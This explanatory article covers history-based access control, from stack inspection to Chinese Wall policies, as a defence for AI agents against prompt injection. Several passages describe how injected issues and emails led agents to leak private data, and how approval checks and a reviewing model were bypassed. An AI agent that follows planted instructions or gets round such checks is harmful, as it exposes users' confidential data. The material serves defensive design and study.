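# History-based access control and information-flow policies for AI agents that read untrusted content

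## Why what an agent has read should limit what it may do

History-based access control is a family of security policies that allow or deny an action based on what the requesting program has already done. Most everyday permissions don't depend on past actions. For example, a file system checks whether a user may open a file, regardless of what the user opened earlier. Under a history-based policy, the system records each access and checks that record before allowing another, so a request that succeeds at the start of a job can fail later.

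The idea of limiting what a program may do based on what it has read is older than AI agents, but it suits them unusually well. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. It reads text written by strangers and acts with its user's permissions. Since that text can steer the agent, what it may safely do next depends on what it has already read.

### The agent loop

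A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, makes it an agent. At each step the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the messages and tool results so far. If the model's continuation is a tool call, such as a request to fetch an issue from a code repository, the harness runs the call with the user's credentials and appends the result to the context. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

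The model never touches the repository or the mail server directly. It proposes a call, and the harness can carry it out or refuse. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the harness as a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it.

An agent's weak spot is its context, where tool results appear in the same stretch of text as the user's request. Harnesses mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give the user's words priority, but the model still has to infer from the text which parts are instructions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, that programmers fix an ordinary system's control logic in code, separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent works out its next step at run time from a mixture of instructions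 and observations.

Prompt injection exploits that mixture. An attacker places text in something the agent will read, worded so that the model acts on it as if it came from the user. The US standards agency NIST calls this agent hijacking, and lists emails, websites and code repositories among the sources that expose an agent to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. An attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it.

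Some evidence suggests why training has not closed the gap. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work Simon Willison summarises on his weblog, found that models judge where a passage came from more by its style than by the markers around it. When the researchers reworded attack texts so that they no longer resembled the expected style, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, although both versions would mean the same thing to a human reader. If this finding is right, the distinction between instructions and data inside a context is a matter of degree, and an attacker can manipulate it.

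### An issue, a private repository and a public comment

Suppose a developer keeps a public code repository, where anybody can file an issue (a bug report or a question), and a private one with unreleased work. She asks her agent to go through the new issues. One of them comes from an attacker, and its text leads the agent to open the private repository and post what it finds there as a comment under the public issue, where the attacker reads it.

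This is a lightly altered version of a real attack. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the original in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) on an agent connected to GitHub's tool server, which lets agents use GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The user only asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, put details from the user's private repositories into a public pull request (a proposed code change): the name of a private project, a plan to move to South America, and a salary. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes the company's own defences, retells the attack with a comment in place of the pull request.

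Nobody had tampered with the tools. Invariant Labs said that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not patch the problem from its side. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asked the user to confirm each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

A permission system that examines each call by itself would allow all three calls, and the agent would leak the secret without violating any permission. Anyone may read a public issue. The developer owns the private repository and gave the agent her access so that it could work there. Maintainers answer bug reports by commenting on issues.

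Stricter per-call rules can't block the attack without also blocking work the developer wants done. A per-call check allows or denies each call without taking account of the calls before it. The developer wants ordinary help with issues, so the check must allow the agent to read the issue and post the comment. On other days she wants help with her private code, so the check must also allow the agent to read the private repository. It will then allow all three calls in a row, which is the attack. To prevent this with per-call rules, the developer would have to permanently withdraw one of the three permissions.

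The check could inspect the argument of *c*, which is the text of the comment, as filters that look for passwords and keys do. But a salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognisable format, and the agent can reword it. To recognise the text as private, the check would need to know what the agent has read.

That knowledge is the access history, a record of what an agent has read and done that a policy can check before the next action. With a history *h*, the decision becomes *d(h, c)*, so the developer can allow the comment when *h* contains only the issue and refuse it when *h* also contains the private repository. Invariant Labs published a blunt rule of this type, which compares each repository call with earlier ones and limits the agent to one repository per session. A session is one continuous run that starts from an empty context. Zhou and Zhang state the general principle that permission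 to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

The rule also blocks some legitimate requests. A developer who wants a public question answered from her private code produces the same sequence as the attack, *r*, *p*, *c*, and gets the same refusal, because a list of accesses does not show whether the developer or the attacker prompted the second step.

Whether an agent's history is dangerous depends on the integrity and confidentiality of the data it has read. Integrity is how far the data can be trusted not to come from an attacker, and confidentiality concerns who may learn it. The public issue has low integrity and contains nothing secret, while the private code is trustworthy and confidential. An agent that has read both and can still post in public has all the parts of what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft records integrity and confidentiality in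 labels that travel with each piece of data.

An agent can leak confidential information even without an attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user named Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't yet allowed to see the figures. An agent that has read both messages may share the figures with Marco while trying to be helpful. Replying to him was safe until the agent read Priya's email, so inspecting his message alone would not reveal the risk.

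### Why the check must sit outside the model

The easiest way to add such a rule is to tell the agent in its instructions never to publish private material. But the model then processes the rule in the same context as the attacker's text, and both influence what it does. An injection that can override the user's task can also override the rule. Microsoft suggests that designers assume a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can make an agent do anything it could do at a user's request.

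Security engineers use a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every protected action and that nothing can bypass. In an agent, it would normally sit in the harness or between the harness and the tools. The harness has a record of the calls it executed, so the monitor can use that record rather than the model's description of events. If the agent opened a private repository, nothing written in an issue can change that fact. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning loop, which an attacker cannot lift by manipulating the context.

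Covering every route is the hard part. Zhou and Zhang note that a single agent action may have effects across several tools, other agents and outside services. A monitor that guards the comment function achieves little if the agent also has a command line with open network access. Willison describes a case from March 2026 in which an attack bypassed the approval check in Snowflake's Cortex agent. The agent treated a file-reading command as safe to run without approval, but an attacker could nest other commands inside it.

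Evidence suggests that people can't be relied on to check an agent's actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's proposed actions, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous requests.

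A second model is therefore a much better guard than a person clicking through prompts. An outside firm made 720 attempts to attack three Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. By late August 2026, however, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode with a method that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison notes that this was not a classic injection, since the model ran code whose effect it had misjudged rather than obeying a planted instruction, but the reviewing model still let the code run. A monitor that looks up whether the agent has opened a private repository avoids this kind of error because it doesn't have to interpret what an action means.

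### How well models resist injected text by themselves

Many of these controls would be unnecessary if models ignored planted instructions reliably enough. Models have become much better at this, but how much better depends heavily on who is attacking.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Much of the public data comes from the security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that none of the models resisted every attack. Gray Swan then turned attacks that worked across several models into a fixed benchmark. The version that Anthropic used in September 2026 has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

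Fixed attacks now fail against the best models nearly every time. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for the strongest model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Newer models have narrowed that gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from safety tests whose items the company keeps private. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker's prompt injection tests, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Models with downloadable weights did far worse. Attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi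 K3.1 Pro.

Adaptive attackers, who adjust their texts to what works, get very different results. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains, making 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan built two versions, an earlier one and a stronger one. The table compares both with the fixed benchmark for two Claude models. The probes in its last row are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

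| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Earlier adaptive attacker, share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, share of attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 18.21% |

Opus 5's failure rate on the same 40 scenarios rose from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario.

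These figures overstate the everyday danger, as Anthropic acknowledges. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks detection with each try. In the Fable 5.1 test, a filter against cyber misuse also diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself, so every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. This suggests that the newer model resists these attacks well, but the filter also diverts requests from users of the product. Adapting does not always help an attacker much. When the agent operated a graphical desktop, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts.

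OpenAI's results show that attacks planted in the content a model reads are much harder to resist than direct attacks from a user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of those that arrived through a tool.

A low rate is an average over the attacks that somebody thought to include. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, could cite 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 in July. By September the figure was 4.8%, on a benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. (The later runs also included diversion to older models, which made little difference for the two models where Anthropic separates the results.)

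Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.1%, this is 1.5% for 15 attempts, close to the 1.0% measured for Fable 5.1, and 63% for 1,000 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% is only a rough estimate. The correlation can also help the attacker, because a text that has worked once will probably work on other agents with the same model and a similar set-up.

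A long run of failed attacks does not prove that an agent is safe. In a public challenge in June 2026, some 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6. Willison was impressed but still advised against relying on the model's resistance where an injection could do irreversible damage. Schneier holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, even though defenses against particular cases are improving. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

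A better model makes the leak rarer for the developer with the two repositories, but how much rarer depends on an attacker she knows nothing about. A monitor that blocks the public comment once the agent has read both the issue and the private code prevents the leak whether injections succeed 1% or 90% of the time, as long as the record of what the agent has read is complete and the agent has no other way to publish.

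## From stack inspection to history-based access control

History-based access control grew out of work on programs that, like AI agents, combined trusted parts with material from untrusted sources. The trusted parts could misuse their access rights on behalf of those sources.

### The confused deputy

Engineers call a program that misuses its rights in this way a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and let it write to any file there, because it recorded usage statistics in one of them. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records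 with debugging output.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which applied to a given write. Checking file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

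An agent with the user's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. Letting the agent choose which authority to use would not help much, because the model would choose with the attacker's text in its context.

### Stack inspection and what it misses

The problem returned in the 1990s, when web browsers began to download small Java programs called applets and run them alongside their own trusted code. An applet with few rights could call a trusted library that had many more. Java addressed this with stack inspection, which Microsoft later used in the Common Language Runtime (CLR), the system that runs .NET programs.

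When one function calls another, the runtime adds a record called a frame to the call stack, and removes it when the called function returns. The stack therefore lists the functions that have started but not yet finished. A policy gives each piece of code a set of static rights before it runs, usually according to its origin. Code from the local disk might get every right, and code from an unknown website only the right to use temporary files. Before a sensitive operation, the runtime checks that every function on the stack has the necessary right. If *S*(*f*) stands for the static rights of a function *f*, the rights available at that moment are

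*S*(*f*₁) ∩ *S*(*f*₂) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*f*ₙ)

where *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the functions now on the stack. An applet that asks a trusted library to read a secret file will fail, because the applet's own frame is still there when the library makes the check.

Sometimes trusted code needs a right that its caller lacks. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) gives the example of a function that looks up the operating system's version in a file. Any applet may know the version, so the function asserts its own right to read files, and the runtime stops checking the callers for that right. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes the algorithm that browsers used at the time. It searched the stack frames from newest to oldest, refused access at the first frame whose code lacked the right, and allowed access at the first frame that had asserted it. If the search reached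 the end of the stack without finding either kind of frame, Netscape's version refused access, while Sun's and Microsoft's allowed it.

Stack inspection misses code that has already returned. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) gives the standard example. A trusted program asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file, then deletes that file. The plug-in has no file rights, but it returns the name of the password file. When the program calls the delete function, the plug-in has already returned, so only the trusted program and the trusted file library are on the stack. Both may delete any file, so stack inspection allows the program to delete the password file.

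Abadi and Fournet think it is impractical, as a general rule, to expect the calling program to check the file name. The caller may be an old library whose programmers never considered attackers, or the code it calls may be determined only at run time. In another of their examples, the untrusted code puts the file name inside an object of a trusted class and returns the object. The trusted program cannot read the name, and when it starts the object, the object deletes the file.

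### Rights that depend on everything that has run

Abadi and Fournet's proposal replaces the stack with a record of the whole execution. They do not need to keep a full log. The runtime stores a single set, the current rights, for each execution unit, which is typically a thread (one sequence of instructions within a program). Whenever a piece of code runs, the runtime updates this set:

new current rights = old current rights ∩ static rights of the code that runs

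The system checks access against the current rights, so it does not need to search the stack. It updates those rights automatically, even for code whose programmers did not consider security. The rights that the plug-in lacked stay lost after it returns, so the later deletion fails.

Only an explicit operation can restore a right, and code can never restore more than its own static rights. A policy can tighten this by forbidding untrusted code to restore anything or by making some losses permanent. Each restoration is visible in the program text, so auditors can find it.

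Abadi and Fournet expected programmers to restore rights in two situations, and proposed a language construct for each. Suppose code with static rights *S* has current rights *C* when it begins a block, and the block itself ends with rights *C*′.

**Grant(*P*)** lets trusted code do something sensitive after less trusted code has run. The block starts with the rights *C* ∪ (*P* ∩ *S*), so the selected rights *P* are available inside it. Afterwards the current rights are *C* ∩ *C*′, so the code loses the extra rights and does not regain any rights it lost inside the block.

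**Accept(*P*)** is for trusted code that calls less trusted code and then continues with the result. The block starts with *C* unchanged. If it finishes normally, the current rights become *C*′ ∪ (*C* ∩ *P* ∩ *S*), which restores the selected rights that the code had before the call. The programmer should check the result inside the block. If a failed check raises an exception that the block doesn't handle, the runtime restores no rights.

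The example uses four rights: to show text on the screen, read files, delete files and connect to the network. The program and the file library have all four, but the plug-in has only the rights to show text and connect to the network.

| Step | Rights under stack inspection | Current rights under the history-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Program starts | show, read, delete, connect | show, read, delete, connect |
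| Plug-in runs | show, connect | show, connect |
| Plug-in has returned | show, read, delete, connect | show, connect |
| Library checks for "delete" | present, so the file is deleted | absent, so the call fails |

To make the honest version of this program work, the programmer puts the plug-in call inside Accept({delete}), along with a check that the name refers to a file in the temporary folder. If the name passes, the rights become {show, connect} ∪ {delete}, so the program can delete the file but still can't read any files. If the plug-in returns the name of the password file, the check raises an exception and the rights stay at {show, connect}.

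The programmer could instead put the deletion inside Grant({delete}). The deletion would then run with {show, connect, delete}, and the rights would return to {show, connect} as soon as it finished. But Grant doesn't check anything, so unless the program tested the file name first, it would delete the password file on its own authority.

Given the same static rights, the history-based rights are always a subset of those under stack inspection. An old program moved to the new model may therefore be refused more often, but it never gains a right. Wrapping every call that could lower the rights in an Accept restores the behaviour of stack inspection. The main difference is that the history-based model restricts rights by default, so a programmer has to notice each safe result instead of each dangerous one. If she overlooks a safe result, the program stops working instead of becoming insecure.

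Banerjee and Naumann, in *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow*, later gave the model a formal semantics and proved that no command can add to a program's rights. They also found that the loss of a right can leak a secret. If a program calls an untrusted function only when some secret condition is true, and loses a right by making the call, then any later test for that right reveals whether the condition was true. Stack inspection avoids this leak because it restores the right when the function returns. *Causality Laundering* (2026) examines a related leak in tool-calling agents, in which the refusal of a call reveals information.

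In this literature, "history" can mean a record of which code has run, as in Abadi and Fournet's work, or a record of sensitive requests. A rule based on the second kind of record might forbid network access after a program has read certain files. *History-Based Access Control with Local Policies* (Bartoletti, Degano and Ferrari, 2005) lets programmers apply such rules to one part of a program. In its example, a browser stops an untrusted applet from connecting to the web once the local disk has been read. A user's additional rule against writing to the disk lasts only while the applet runs, so the browser can still write its own log afterwards. The full record is kept when a rule's scope ends, and a later rule still applies to everything that happened before. Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session is also a rule about requests.

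Neither form of code-based control became a lasting part of mainstream software. Abadi and Fournet had written only pieces of their mechanism, and thought detailed performance tests would not be very meaningful until someone built it into the CLR. Java abandoned stack inspection in version 24, which permanently disabled the Security Manager, the component behind it. In *JEP 486*, the proposal for this change, Mullan and Buckley explain that developers rarely used the Security Manager to secure server software and that maintaining it took a lot of work. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* announces that a future release will also remove its programming interface.

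### Authorised code that the history blocks

In *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007), Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann objected that history-based control also blocks code that should be allowed to proceed. In their example, a trusted program calls a class that has no permissions and only prints "The program has started". When the program then tries to open a file that it is allowed to write, the runtime denies access because code without that permission has already run, even though printing the message had no effect on the file. If the programmer swaps the two lines, the program works. Such a fault can easily survive testing because it appears only when the components run in a particular order.

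The programmer could use Grant to avoid the refusal, but that can allow an attack. Pistoia and colleagues describe a trusted class that opens its log file under its own authority and keeps the file's name in a field that any code can change. If an untrusted client puts the name of a password file in the field and calls the class to start logging, the class overwrites the passwords. Grant restores the right to write regardless of where the name came from.

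Their alternative, information-based access control, asks which code influenced the operation. Each value carries a label, which is a set of permissions that limits how far the program can trust the value. A value computed from two others gets the intersection of their labels. When code with static rights *S* stores a value with label *R* in a variable, the new label is

*pc* ∩ *S* ∩ *R*

The set *pc* is the label of the decisions that brought the program to this point. It is needed because one value can affect another without being copied. If an untrusted value decides whether the program sets a variable to "true", then the variable depends on that value. This holds even when the program skips the assignment, because the unchanged variable also reveals something about the untrusted value. The runtime therefore lowers the labels of variables that the branch not taken would have changed, and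 finding those variables requires some analysis of the program.

Before a sensitive operation, the runtime inspects the stack as usual, then checks the labels of all the values the operation reads. A file name supplied by a class with no permissions has an empty label, so the deletion in the plug-in example fails. The attack on the log file also fails, despite the asserted authority. The program that prints a harmless message succeeds because the file name came from the trusted program.

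Pistoia and colleagues proved that their labels ensure noninterference, meaning that untrusted values don't influence trusted outputs. If two runs of a program start with the same trusted values and different untrusted ones, and both finish and pass the checks, their trusted outputs are equal. The published proof covers a simplified language without objects in shared memory, and the team had implemented only the part of the approach that catches untrusted values in code that asserts its own authority. A real case of this problem occurred in the Eclipse programming environment, where a component used its authority to read a system property and a class without that permission could influence which property it read.

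Abadi and Fournet had anticipated the objection to some extent. They called their model a "pragmatic approximation" to information-flow control, since it tracks which code runs but not how data depend on each other. They thought full tracking of information was often too restrictive and impractical for general-purpose systems. The dispute is about how much tracking is worth doing. Labels on every value permit more honest programs, but somebody has to maintain them through every assignment and branch. A single set of current rights is much easier to maintain, but it treats all code that has run as if it had influenced the current operation.

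### From returned code to text in a context

These papers are about programs, so they apply to agents only by analogy. A tool result resembles the return value of a plug-in, and a harness that examines each call separately has the same gap as stack inspection.

A policy could assign static rights to documents by origin, listing for each origin the actions that an agent may still take after reading text from it. The context is the natural execution unit, because all the text in it can affect the next call. Whenever a document enters the context, the harness would intersect the agent's current rights with the document's set. Suppose the developer's agent starts with the rights to read issues, read private code and comment in public, and that issues from strangers have the set {read issues, comment}. After reading the first issue, the agent can no longer open the private repository, and the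 attack fails at its second step. If the agent delegates work to a helper agent, Abadi and Fournet's rules for threads suggest that the helper should start with its parent's current rights and that, when it reports back, the parent should keep only the rights that both still have.

Intersection can't express every useful rule. The developer might want to allow a public comment after the agent has read either a stranger's issue or private code, but not after it has read both. No choice of sets achieves this, because a right in both sets is also in their intersection. The policy could make each read remove the right to the other, as Chinese Wall policies do, but then the agent could not read both even to write a private report for the developer.

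*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a defence for agents, called a fence, that is very close to the automatic update. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The defence is good enough if an attacker can make the real agent leak or do only what they could also make the reference agent leak or do. Paying an invoice that names the attacker as payee does not count as a failure, since the reference agent would pay it too. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that a fence meets this standard in models of three attacks, including one on Microsoft 365 Copilot and one on GitHub Copilot.

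The proofs assume that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, but an agent in the ordinary loop does not. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds the conditions that no trusted input may restore a revoked tool and that each injection may trigger only single tool calls. If injected text can run a whole program, the fence also needs a sandbox.

The objection about blocked code applies to fences too. In the third attack, from a benchmark of banking tasks, a bill contains a request for a second payment to the attacker. The fence blocks both that payment and the legitimate payment of the bill. A list of known payees blocks fewer legitimate payments, but it can't stop an injection from paying a listed company twice. The order of events matters as much as in Pistoia and colleagues' example, but here a designer can make use of it. If an agent makes its sensitive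 calls before its first untrusted read, the fence doesn't block them. Dongol also shows that a fence is useless if it takes effect after the agent has read both the attacker's email and a secret, since an injection can act first.

Accept corresponds to a decision to trust a result after checking it, which work on agents calls endorsement. The analogy with code starts to fail here. In the plug-in example, a programmer had decided in advance that the program would delete one file, and the plug-in could choose only which file. An instruction planted in text can also choose the action. The agent that receives it is then no longer a trusted caller, so the harness or the user has to perform the check that Accept depends on. Origins are also harder to assign to text than to code. A plug-in usually comes from one supplier, but an issue thread can contain comments from the maintainer and ten strangers.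 The harness must either separate the comments or treat the whole thread as coming from its least trusted author.

A larger difference is that a document's influence persists in the agent's context. After a program accepts a file name, it normally keeps the name and nothing else from the plug-in. An agent keeps the whole document, and the model reads it again at every later step. Checking one value in the document leaves the other sentences unchecked. Dongol's models include an agent that works in a loop and gets its tools back at the start of each round, with the earlier emails still in its context. An injection in an old email can then make the agent use the restored tools, and the agent fails every test. Starting a fresh session in each round fixes the problem.

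Grant carries over to agents better than Accept because its extra rights end with the operation. The nearest equivalent is a user's approval of one exact call. In Dongol's models this works, provided the language model eventually stops following injected instructions, but the agent loses its honest reply. Approving the next use of a tool regardless of its arguments does not work, because an injected call can replace the one the user intended.

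The information-based alternative is the hardest to apply to agents. It depends on following values through a program's variables and branches, but a language model computes each call from its entire context, with no comparable steps for a harness to trace. To be safe, a harness has to assume that every document in the context influenced every later call. Each call then gets the intersection of all the documents' labels, which is equivalent to the history-based rule and blocks the same legitimate work. To do better, a harness has to establish which documents affected a call, or keep untrusted text out of the context in which the model chooses its calls.

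## Chinese Wall policies: access that depends on earlier choices

A Chinese Wall policy removes access because of what somebody already knows, whereas in Abadi and Fournet's model a program loses rights because less trusted code has run. The idea comes from finance, where an analyst who advises one bank must not see a competitor's confidential plans. Brewer and Nash formalized this practice in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). British stock exchange requirements for such walls had the force of law at the time, and a firm that implemented them correctly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

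A new analyst may open the files of any company. Once she has read about one bank, the system refuses her every other bank, though she can still pick any oil company. Nobody has to decide in advance which bank she will work on. (Abadi and Fournet later showed how to encode a policy of this kind with their current rights.)

### Datasets, conflicts and the record of access

Brewer and Nash sort information into three levels. An object is a file about a single company. All the objects about one company form its company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. Let *y*(*o*) be the dataset of an object *o*, and *x*(*o*) its conflict-of-interest class. A subject is a user or a program acting for a user.

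The access history is a table *N* with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The entry *N*(*s*, *o*) becomes true when subject *s* first accesses object *o*, and it stays true.

**Read rule.** Subject *s* may access object *o* if every object *o*′ that *s* has already accessed satisfies

*y*(*o*′) = *y*(*o*) or *x*(*o*′) ≠ *x*(*o*)

The new object must therefore come from a dataset the subject has already opened or from a class in which she has opened nothing. A subject with an empty row can open any object first, but she can never open more than one dataset in each class. A firm that covers five competing car makers therefore needs at least five analysts. Five may not be enough if the firm also covers two competing oil companies, because all five analysts could choose the same one and leave nobody to read the other's files.

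Analysts also need to compare companies across a market, so Brewer and Nash reserve one dataset, *y*₀, for sanitised information, which is disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it describes. This dataset is the only one in its class, so everybody can read it. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitisation works and do not specify a method.

The read rule can't stop information from leaking through a shared file. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992) gives an example with two banks and an oil company. John works on Bank A and the oil company, and Jane works on Bank B and the oil company. Both obey the read rule. But if a program running with John's access copies Bank A's data into the oil company's files, Jane can read about both banks.

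**Write rule.** Subject *s* may write to object *o* if the read rule allows *s* to access *o* and every object *o*′ that *s* has accessed satisfies

*y*(*o*′) = *y*(*o*) or *y*(*o*′) = *y*₀

So apart from sanitised information, everything the subject has read must come from the dataset she is writing to. The table shows how both rules apply to an analyst who starts with an empty record.

| Read so far | May still read | May still write to |
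|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only sanitised information | Everything | Any dataset |
| Bank A | Bank A, oil company, sanitised | Bank A |
| Bank A, then the oil company | Bank A, oil company, sanitised | Nothing |
| Oil company | Bank A, Bank B, oil company, sanitised | Oil company |
| Oil company, then Bank B | Bank B, oil company, sanitised | Nothing |

Once she reads about a second company, she can't write to any dataset, even though the two companies don't compete. She loses the right to update Bank A's file and doesn't get it back, because entries in the table are never erased. Reading about even one company also stops her from writing to the sanitised dataset.

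With the write rule, Brewer and Nash could prove that unsanitised information never leaves its own dataset. Sandhu thought the rule unacceptably restrictive for any system that does more than store documents for reading. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found it very restrictive. He proposed letting the conflicts change over time, so that the system prevents indirect leaks by adding walls.

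### One user, several sessions

Sandhu traced the problem to the word "subject", which Brewer and Nash used for both people and programs. No write rule can stop a dishonest consultant from telephoning a newspaper. The rule protects against a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something its user doesn't want. It is tolerable to restrict each program to one company, but not each person.

He also rejected Brewer and Nash's claim that the Bell-LaPadula model could not express their policy. Bell-LaPadula is the classic military model of confidentiality, in which people and documents have labels, and people may not read above their own label or write below it. Brewer and Nash had tried giving each analyst a permitted combination of companies in advance. This took away the analyst's free choice, and it failed when a colleague fell ill, because a manager couldn't safely assign her the colleague's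 bank client without knowing whether she had already read a competitor's files. Bell-LaPadula keeps no record of which files she has read.

Sandhu's labels have one position for each conflict class. Each position holds a company, or ⊥ if the data contains nothing from that class. If banks are the first class and oil companies the second, a file about Bank A has the label [Bank A, ⊥]. One label dominates another if the two agree wherever the second isn't ⊥. To combine two labels, the system replaces each ⊥ in one with the entry in the same position of the other. If the labels have different companies in the same position, the result is a special top label that no subject may hold.

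A user starts at [⊥, ⊥], and her label rises as she reads. The system refuses any read that would raise it to the top. Her label therefore summarizes her access history, recording which companies' files she has read but not the individual files or their order.

Each time she logs in, however, she chooses a label for that session, and her own label must dominate it. A user at [Bank A, Oil] can work at four labels:

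- [Bank A, Oil], to read about both companies together
- [Bank A, ⊥], to read and update Bank A's files
- [⊥, Oil], to do the same for the oil company
- [⊥, ⊥], to read and write public information

The session's label stays fixed, and every program in it inherits that label. Under the two Bell-LaPadula rules, a program *S* may read an object *O* if *L*(*S*) dominates *L*(*O*), and write to it if *L*(*O*) dominates *L*(*S*). The user can now do all her work, though not in one session. Sandhu's refutation depends on adding a user label that rises, so the history is now recorded in that label instead of in the table *N*.

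His threat model fits AI agents well. An agent that follows a planted instruction is much like a Trojan horse, since it uses Jane's access for a purpose she didn't choose. Treating each agent session as a program with a fixed label limits the damage without restricting Jane's own access.

### Writing rights that a later read removes

Brewer and Nash proved their theorems by hand and left some definitions vague. Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, made the rules precise and checked all four theorems by machine. They used {log}, an automated set-theory solver, for most of the work and the Coq proof assistant for the information-flow theorem.

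The original rules did not specify whether writing to a file also counts as having read it. If it does, an analyst who writes to Bank A's file loses access to Bank B. If it doesn't, an analyst who has read nothing confidential may write to every dataset, because she can reveal only her own knowledge. Capozucca and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which interpretation was right, but found that both are safe and can coexist in one system.

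They also pointed out that a read can revoke an existing right to write, which is easy to miss in the original. Brewer and Nash's rules imply this because the system repeats the check at every write. Capozucca and colleagues added a second table, *W*, that lists current write permissions. When a subject asks to read a new company's data, the system can either refuse the read or allow it and delete her write permissions for other datasets.

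Allowing the read without changing *W* is unsafe. Suppose John may write to the oil company's files and then reads Bank A's files. If he keeps that write permission, he can copy Bank A's data into the oil company's files, where Jane, who works on Bank B, will read it. The solver reported that this weaker read rule breaks the write rule.

The explicit table lets the system warn a subject before a read that will remove one of her write permissions. An agent's harness could use the same warning to save a half-finished report before opening another client's file, or to ask the user whether reading that file is worth losing the permission.

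Brewer and Nash had not defined information flow, so Capozucca and colleagues adapted a definition from Kessler for their flow theorem. Information can flow from one object to another if a chain of subjects connects them, each reading an object and later writing to the next. The steps need not all be permitted at once, because a file may keep copied data long after the subject that copied it has lost the right to write to that file. Under the theorem, unsanitised information stays in its own dataset along every such chain. The theorem covers flows between objects, and they left for later a check that no person indirectly receives information from two competitors.

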